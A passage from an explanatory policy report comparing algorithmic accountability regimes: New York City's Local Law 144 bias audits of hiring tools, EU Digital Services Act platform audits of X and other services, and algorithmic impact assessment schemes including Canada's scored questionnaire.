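The calculation shows why a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, although real ratios are not independent and the two samples differ. Some groups are so small that one or two applicants can change the result.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of comparisons containing a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

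Auditors did not calculate the ratio consistently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes produced a benchmark group that did not have the highest rate. Besides a standard formula, comparable audits need rules on how to combine data and whether a very small group can be the benchmark.

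### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors must report how many applicants did not state their race or sex, but they leave these applicants out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants had not given this information, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had.

A small number of missing answers can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, and rejects 30 more applicants whose sex is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. The table shows how that ratio would change if the auditor learned the sex of those 30 applicants.

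| The 30 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | 41 / 100 = 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 15 men and 15 women | 50 / 115 ≈ 0.43 | 41 / 115 ≈ 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 13 men and 17 women | 50 / 113 ≈ 0.44 | 41 / 117 ≈ 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 30 women | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | 41 / 130 ≈ 0.32 | 0.63 |

The ratio falls below 0.8 if just 17 of the 30 are women. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, for example if women were slightly more likely than men to leave the question blank.

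Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing answers could move the ratios in real audits. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower rate assumes that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to this group and failed, and the upper rate assumes that they all belonged to it and succeeded. The researchers divided both rates by the highest published rate to get a range for the impact ratio. The range extended below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios they could test.

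That figure describes a worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that readers cannot rely on a published ratio of 0.85 when many applicants are missing from it, but neither estimates how many tools are biased.

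Employers can't fully solve this problem, because they can't make applicants answer and the city's rules don't let auditors guess their answers. But an auditor can usually find out whether the tool selected the people who left the question blank. In the worked example, learning that the tool rejected all 30 of them would rule out the upper half of the range. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the unknown group's selection rate along with the range, which would take almost no extra work.

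### Whose applicants are in the data?

An auditor can use data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful test, but the combined result can hide what happens at one of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
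| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 510 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

If Employer A posts the combined audit, its applicants see 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and in theory it could contain none. They also found that different companies had posted reports with identical results. Audits of HireVue's tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses. Pooling is lawful and may explain the overlap, but the reports did not make this clear.

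About three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records. Another 16% used test data, which the law permits when real records are too few. The source was unclear in the remaining 9%. The law does not say how to construct test data, and some auditors did it badly. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't reveal anything about the tool. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

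The reports were also hard to track. The city has no public collection of them, and some employers or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have missed the annual deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere the researchers didn't look.

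Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring tools. The team published its data and code, so a vendor can check whether the team misread its audit.

### What the auditors said

In late 2023, the British Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research group Data & Society interviewed 17 practitioners and experts for the institute's *Code & conduct* (2024). They concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer. They found only about 20 employers with a published audit. Many of the same researchers worked on *Null Compliance*, so this count does not independently confirm the 18 reported there.

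The interviews help explain why even willing companies had difficulty. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and the law gives them no specific right to it. For example, a vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' answers about race and sex, so the auditor needs cooperation from both. Auditors also disagreed about their role, since the law gives little guidance on what they should do beyond calculating ratios. Some worried that the loose wording would let less scrupulous firms pick favourable data.

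The auditors credited the law with giving them a standard test and prompting some clients to adopt wider safeguards that they might not otherwise have considered. A count of published reports would miss these safeguards, but auditors are not neutral about the value of audits, and the interviews cannot show how many companies changed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticised the law's "theory of change", the assumption that publishing a result will lead somebody to act on it. A job applicant who finds a ratio of 0.7 can complain or avoid the employer, but cannot make it stop using the tool, and most applicants need a job more than to punish an employer.

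### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the system "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints and received "very few", according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by phoning 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the staff's calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt).

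Better phone routing would not have been enough, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that decides its tool is outside the law does not have to send one. The people with the best reason to complain may therefore not know that they have grounds to.

The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody had yet fully investigated these possible violations, and one company could account for several. Still, the difference suggests that the department's reviews were superficial. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

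All 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The lists contained only companies that had published something, so the check could not have found an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Both points have some force, because a missing audit does not prove a violation and the city had given the department a difficult law without the money to enforce it. But the department was unlikely to find much evidence of violations when it seldom looked for them.

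The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, checks on whether companies renew their audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

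### Rubric, disclosure or enforcement?

Some failures were clearly failures of enforcement. The law requires each report to give the date when the employer first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of audits, an omission that a basic check could have caught. Weak enforcement also gives employers less reason to comply. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to about $550,000 for that violation. If it puts its chance of being caught at 1 in 100, the expected fine is about $5,500, which may be less than the cost of an audit.

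Stricter enforcement alone would have produced more reports with the same weaknesses, because the law allows pooling data, using the median and leaving out applicants of unknown race. Better disclosure would help with some of these weaknesses. For instance, an employer could publish its own applicants' results beside the pooled ones and keep old reports online. A public register would make the reports easier to find and show when an employer replaced one.

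The rubric has other problems. Disclosure cannot reveal bias by age or disability if nobody measured it, and an audit based on the median does not show what happens at the employer's actual cut-off. The lack of a pass mark is harder to judge, because a ratio below 0.8 can be lawful and a fixed limit would encourage clients to choose whichever data put them above it. The city could instead require an employer with a low ratio to send the Commission on Human Rights an explanation and evidence that the tool is related to the job, so that a body with power over the employer would have to read the result.

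The definition of a covered tool did the most damage because it affects everything else. It severely weakens enforcement, since the department cannot tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law without asking how the employer weighs the tool's score. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, but this would still miss employers who decide they are exempt. The city could close the gap by requiring every large employer that screens applicants with software to file either an audit or a short signed statement of why it doesn't need one. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and the department could check a sample of the statements.

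### What the city has done since

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. Levine's priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine can issue subpoenas, which could show how much weight an employer actually gives a score.

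The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. This differs markedly from Mayuga's "education-first approach". More staff and a tougher commissioner address the department's complaint about resources, but they do not change the definition of a covered tool.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not address the main weaknesses and places no new duty on private employers.

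A pending bill, Introduction 2602, would go much further by requiring outside validation of AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the bill does not adequately separate risky systems from harmless ones, and that several of the Council's AI proposals would bind companies to standards nobody has yet written. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but Local Law 144 supports its second objection. The city required an audit before defining one, and the later definition let many employers decide for themselves whether they needed it. Under Introduction 2602, however, a company could not avoid validation by claiming that its tool played too small a part to count, as it could under Local Law 144.

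Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives Connecticut employers a reason to commission careful audits, since a flimsy one would be poor evidence, but they have no duty to show anyone the results before somebody sues.

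## What changes when the audited company must answer in public?

In New York City, an employer decides whether its hiring tool needs an audit. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services need one by listing the largest online services. A platform or search engine qualifies if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Once listed, it must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's report and answer each recommendation in writing. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 to a list that already included TikTok, X, AliExpress and services run by Google and Meta.

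Article 37 of the Act requires audits of whether a platform meets its legal duties, rather than of a single algorithm. But platforms use software to remove posts, rank videos and choose ads, so many of the duties concern automated decisions. The auditor must check, for instance, whether people can appeal the removal of a post, whether the platform explains how it picks recommendations, and whether it shows children ads based on profiles of them. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, which means examining their own moderation and recommendation systems.

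### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. The platform still chooses its auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat, but it must first check the firm's independence and expertise. The European Commission tells platforms to look for other work the firm has done for them, such as designing internal controls or testing content moderation.

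The platform and the auditor sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit and sets a procedure for resolving disputes. The auditor must attach the agreement to the audit report. Before any testing, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the "benchmarks" it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also provide access to all necessary data, computer systems, staff and premises.

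The auditor next estimates three risks for each obligation. Suppose a platform must promptly tell users what it decided about posts they reported. The inherent risk of late notices is high if reports arrive in many languages. The control risk is that the platform's own checks fail to catch late notices, and the detection risk is that the auditor misses them too. If 2% of notices were late, a random sample of 60 would have about a 30% chance of containing no late ones, and a sample of 200 would have about a 2% chance.

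The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would change the conclusion. The platform in this example fails at a threshold of 1% and passes at 5%. The auditor must publish the threshold and justify the sample.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on its benchmarks.
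- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

| Part of the rubric | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| The obligations | The Act |
| Level of assurance, conclusions and how they combine | The Commission's regulation |
| Format of the audit report and the company's reply | Templates in the regulation |
| Benchmarks for complying with each obligation | The platform |
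| Criteria, materiality thresholds, tests and samples | The auditor, who must base the criteria on the platform's benchmarks |

The benchmarks are the weak point because a platform can influence the standard that the auditor applies to it. If an auditor thinks a platform's benchmark is too lenient but finds that the platform met it, the auditor is supposed to conclude "positive with comments".

The accounting firm BDO states in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. BDO's criterion for the first obligation, having a contact point for authorities, repeats the Act's wording. Repeating the wording works for a contact point, which either exists or doesn't, but it would not help an auditor decide whether a platform's protection of children is "appropriate and proportionate", as the Act also requires.

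Auditors do not always follow even the fixed parts. The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, in 2024. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI describes reasonable assurance as "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". FTI says it used this wording because there was no other pertinent definition, but the Commission's regulation defines the term as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance.

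### The company's reply

A platform must adopt an audit implementation report within one month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. In that report, it must explain what it will do about each recommendation, or justify its refusal and describe any alternative. The platform sends the audit and the implementation report to the Commission and a national regulator, and must publish both within three months of receiving the audit.

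Before publication, the platform may remove confidential information and details that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. It must still send the regulators the full version and explain the cuts. The proper scope of this exception is disputed. The Commission refused a request for X's risk assessment, and in September 2024 the case went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. X later published a version with parts blacked out. The Ombudsman objected that only information that could reasonably be regarded as sensitive may stay secret. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman closed the case in May 2026 with the Commission still refusing to reconsider.

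FTI completed its audit on 27 August 2024, and X's reply is dated 27 September. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X reports that it had already repaired a faulty contact page and promises to publish the accuracy of its content moderation separately for each EU language.

X refused a more demanding recommendation to introduce strong age checks to protect children. FTI had found that X accepted whatever age a user entered unless it had evidence to the contrary, and gave a negative conclusion. X responded that children were a very small share of its users, that the Act did not prescribe any method, and that the technical standard FTI mentioned could involve collecting personal data that the Act does not require platforms to collect. It also said the Commission was preparing guidelines.

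The point about personal data is reasonable, and FTI accepted that X had no duty to collect more data to identify children. The argument about numbers is weaker. X told FTI that about 3% of its users were minors, and if that figure relies on the ages users entered, it has the same flaw that FTI criticised.

Because the exchange is public, readers can compare it with what happened next. The Commission published its guidelines on 14 July 2025, and they no longer treat a self-declared age as sufficient on its own, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. By then X had hired BDO, whose audit period had ended two weeks earlier. BDO did not reach a negative conclusion on any obligation, including this one. X may have improved, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy than the first auditor.

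### How this differs from negotiating over a draft

Companies scored by the Foundation Model Transparency Index contested their draft scores in private, so readers could not see which arguments changed a score. Under the Digital Services Act, readers can see the auditor's finding and recommendation together with the company's reply. The company replies after the auditor has signed the report, so it cannot use the reply to improve the result.

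The public reply also shows what kind of challenge a company is making. FTI wanted X to adopt a detailed, repeatable process for finding "dark patterns", designs that deceive or manipulate users. X answered that the Act does not require such a process and that it already had its own. A regulator can settle the first point by reading the law and the second by asking for the documents.

Correcting simple mistakes privately is still useful, but readers cannot see everything the company and the auditor settled before the final version. FTI does mention one such change, which X made to its procedure for researchers' data requests after FTI found a gap in it.

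A duty to reply also does little when the auditor cannot get the evidence. FTI left out assessments of obligations for which it had too little evidence, and reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had limited what it could collect. For example, FTI could not determine whether X handled reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. Missing access leads to the worst rating under Kim and colleagues' rubric, but here it led to no conclusion.

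### From a comment to a fine

The Act requires platforms to keep a public, searchable library of the ads they show, including who paid for each one and whom it targeted. FTI concluded in 2024 that X's library complied and contained the required information about ads. It noted that the download file kept growing and that users could search only one EU country at a time, and it recommended deleting old records and allowing broader searches.

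X refused, saying that the Commission was already investigating the same obligation and might disagree with FTI, so it would wait for the Commission's decision. It did not defend the search function itself. Waiting would be reasonable if the change required an expensive redesign, but it is a weak reason not to let people search two countries at once.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. The decision covered the ad library, the verification badge and researchers' access to public data. The table compares the decision with the two audits.

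| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | X's reply, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design | Controls insufficient | Refused | No conclusion | Breach: misleading verification badge |
| Keep an ad library | Compliant, with comments | Refused | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data | No recommendation | No entry | No conclusion | Breach |

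FTI was right to be concerned about deceptive design, although its summary of that finding covers X's internal process and does not mention the badge. On the other two obligations, its audit gave little warning of a breach.

This does not prove that FTI was careless. FTI examined the year to August 2024, while the Commission opened its case in December 2023 and decided it two years later. FTI also had to start from X's benchmarks, whereas the Commission interprets the law itself. But the periods overlapped, and a reader who relied on the audit would have thought the ad library needed only minor improvements.

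The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*, published in July 2026, lists promised repairs that include better searches, faster responses and more information about each ad. X agreed to improve the search function almost two years after FTI first recommended it, and only after being fined.

There is less to compare for other platforms. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines by December 2026, 86% of it on the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to reach conclusions on how the company handled systemic risk, and Temu had not published any audit by December 2025.

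### Why auditors withheld conclusions

X's second auditor belonged to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises its members not to reach a conclusion in many cases when the Commission is already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors had withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations. Only X received a negative conclusion on systemic risk, and its first auditor, FTI, was not following the group's advice. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

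The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO made the same argument about X. But an auditor never has every relevant document, and FTI showed that it was possible to reach conclusions during an investigation. Albert suggests that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. That is a real concern, but an auditor could publish its test results and evidence without a conclusion, and regulators and researchers could use them.

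A Commission decision can take years. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded three, two with binding commitments from the company under investigation and one with the fine on X. X in its reply and BDO in its audit both deferred to the Commission, so neither addressed the disputed obligations in the meantime.

BDO's audit covered 75 requirements. It reached no conclusion on ten because of the Commission's investigations. For another 14, nothing had happened during the period that would allow a full test, so BDO examined only the design of X's processes. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments. One of the ten concerned the fair handling of reports of illegal content, which is among X's most important moderation duties. FTI had lacked evidence on it the year before, so the public still had no auditor's conclusion on it after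 two compulsory audits.

BDO nevertheless called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)". The Commission's rules reserve a negative opinion for a platform with at least one negative conclusion, and BDO reached none. Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem with investigations, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. Someone comparing only the headline results would wrongly think that X's auditor had found a violation and that Meta's had found nothing wrong.

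X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then hired a firm whose industry group advised silence on the same subject. Albert warns that a platform could replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one in this way. Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence.

### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for individual obligations in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG conducted some of these audits itself.

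| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100% but leaves out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the steady improvement KPMG describes could partly come from auditors judging fewer obligations. If auditors reached 100 conclusions in one round, split as in 2024, and declined to judge five of the 11 failures the next year, the negative share would fall from 11% to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, although no platform had changed anything. Nobody has published how much of the reported improvement came about this way. Four platforms also published audits for the first time in 2025, so the two columns describe different groups.

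The overall opinions are even less informative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. If a platform had 75 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have about a 99% chance of failing at least one. Failures tend to cluster in practice, but readers still can't identify the services that did badly from an opinion that nearly all of them receive.

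Differences in format can also distort the rankings. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024 and had the highest share in 2025. Its auditor judged each article of the Act as a whole, and KPMG counted that result once for every obligation in the article, so one failure could count several times.

The results for single obligations are more useful. In 2025, 43% of audits were negative on the rule that platforms handling reports of illegal content must promptly tell people what they decided and how to challenge it. This gives regulators a specific and widespread problem to pursue, and one that directly matters to people affected by moderation decisions.

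The third round was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compared their protection of children with the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write.

Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The company had to defend its position in public, but only a regulator or a court can force it to change.

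### Did the auditors test the algorithms?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked compliance with the rules on recommendations, ads aimed at children and ads based on sensitive data. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure. These work well for a stable accounting system, but a recommendation system responds differently to each user and can change after the audit.

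Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have missed that these explanations were false.

One study proposes that auditors simulate users and observe what the system does. To test whether a platform profiles children for advertising, an auditor could create accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, have some watch football and others watch cookery, and compare the ads. If the ads consistently matched the videos, the platform would have to explain why. The study covers only four services and the first round of audits, so later audits may be better.

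The law partly explains the lack of such tests. Auditors must analyse every obligation and test the platform's internal controls, but they have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. In its explanatory notes, the Commission says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, for example in simulated environments or with data collected from the live service. Moving that sentence into the binding rules would be a simple improvement.

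Audits of content moderation also need carefully chosen samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between samples taken before and after a platform moderates its content. Suppose users upload 1,000 posts, 50 of them illegal. The platform removes 40 illegal posts and, by mistake, 20 legal ones. An auditor who examines the remaining 940 posts can find the 10 illegal ones that the platform missed, but not the 20 wrongful removals. To find both kinds of mistake, the auditor needs the posts from before moderation, which outsiders usually cannot get. An auditor with legal access to the platform's systems can ask for them.

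Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing systemic risks. For example, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

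Auditors acknowledge part of the problem. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to broad and subjective interpretation of the rules, and calls for more guidance. It also found that some reports did not consistently explain how the auditor tested each obligation. BDO warns that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results. If so, two competent auditors could disagree about the same platform, and the remedy is for the Commission to set more of the benchmarks.

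Little evidence so far suggests that the audits have improved how platforms assess risks that are harder to measure. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to public debate and elections.

### When the company cannot refuse

Under the plan that the Commission accepted from X in July 2026, an independent auditor will check the promised changes to the ad library and researchers' access, and X must fully implement any recommendations. This closes one gap in the annual audits, where X could refuse recommendations as long as it gave a reason.

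The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, called X's action plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement", according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The European Commission later accepted the plan after clarifying key requirements. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out, which gives it until January 2027.

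The Commission should not make every auditor's recommendation equally binding, because auditors can misread the law and platforms need a way to object. But it could set a deadline for ruling on important refusals to follow recommendations, so that a platform could not cite an open investigation to delay its answer for years. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week consultation on how the Act has worked, including how companies comply and what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

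## Would disclosure rules for algorithmic impact assessments make audits more accountable?

The Digital Services Act requires an audited platform to respond publicly to its auditor, but it gives the platform's users no formal role in that exchange. Several schemes for algorithmic impact assessments would give affected people a formal role. An assessment predicts harm instead of giving a verdict, but designing these schemes meant deciding who should read the document and what a reader could do about it, and anyone regulating audits must make the same decisions.

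### Three proposals

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) is an early proposal for public agencies, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. It draws on environmental law, under which US federal agencies must publish the expected effects of a project. Before buying a system, an agency would publish its definition of "automated decision system" and describe each system's purpose, reach and timetable. It would assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and explain how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public could then comment. If the agency hid a system or overlooked a serious concern, people could challenge the agency before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

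Under this proposal, an agency would have to publish its definition even if it believed it had no such systems, so that outsiders could judge whether the definition was reasonable. New York City's employers make that judgement in private. Reisman and colleagues also want agencies, before signing a contract, to make vendors waive trade secrecy over testing and disparate impact. Agencies have the most bargaining power then, because they can still buy from someone else.

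The proposal's example is New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave the police its software for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. A public assessment would have started the debate over the contract earlier. It would also have required an oversight body willing to rule against the police and money for researchers, and the proposal cannot guarantee either.

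*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research group Data & Society, lists ten components that any impact assessment scheme must settle, but does not prescribe a single form. Four concern authority: where the scheme gets its legitimacy, who must answer to whom, what event triggers an assessment and how long it remains valid. Three concern the work itself: the method, the assessors and the impacts they measure. The other three are public access, public consultation, and the link between harms and redress. The list is a good test of a law, because a scheme can have a detailed method and still leave out redress.

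The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 design for health data is more specific. Companies and researchers who wanted medical images from a planned British health service platform would write an assessment of their project's possible harms, discuss those harms in a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A committee would read the revised version before deciding whether to release the data, and the health service would publish that version. Because the committee could refuse, applicants would have a practical reason to take the workshop seriously. An audit firm has no comparable power over a client that already owns its data.

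### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has the best working example of a public, scored assessment. Its departments must publish one before they start using an automated decision system. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a department cannot avoid the duty by giving a tool's score little weight, as a New York employer can.

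The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, contains the current scoring rules. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, which produce a raw impact score, and 41 about safeguards, which produce a mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
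| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above 75%.

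The department's duties depend on the level. The next table lists the main ones in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
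| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for refusals | Individual, for refusals | Individual, for refusals |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human makes it | A human makes it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and more transparency. Its 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have extended notices to Level I and required a senior official's approval at every level. Under the current guidance, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

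### How one point can change the duties

Suppose a department wants software to shortlist job applicants, and its assessment answers score 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which is Level III. The government's public portal contains an actual assessment of a staffing pilot, called Knockri.

| | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards just below the threshold | 93 | 61 of 77 (79%) | 93 (55%) | III |
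| One more mitigation point | 93 | 62 of 77 (81%) | 93 × 0.85 ≈ 79 (47%) | II |
| Ten risk points unknown | 83 | 61 of 77 (79%) | 83 (49%) | II |

One extra mitigation point drops the system to Level II. (Subtracting 15 percentage points instead would give 40%, which is also Level II.) The 2023 duties would then no longer require a human to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system. The deduction has the same effect on raw scores from 51% to about 59%.

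A discount for safeguards is reasonable in principle because it rewards departments for adopting them, but a department can get it without adopting the safeguards that matter most for its system. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87%, and get the full discount.

The last row of the table shows a more serious flaw. The Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but it means that unknown risks are scored as if they were low. A department that has not investigated its training data can therefore get a lower level than one that investigated and found problems. Kim and colleagues' maturity matrix instead penalises missing evidence. Canada could fix the flaw by giving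 unknown risks the highest score until the department finds the answer.

Adding up the points can also hide a severe harm. A system with the worst answer to every question in the impact section, and no risk points elsewhere, would score 52 of 169 (31%), which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real system is unlikely to score this way, but this example shows why a scored rubric needs a few answers that raise the level whatever the total score.

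*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the Canadian tool is the only one in its comparison that scores answers in real time. The paper was a classroom study and did not test whether officials adjust their answers to get a lower level, but they could easily do so because they can see the result before publishing anything.

### Who checks the answers?

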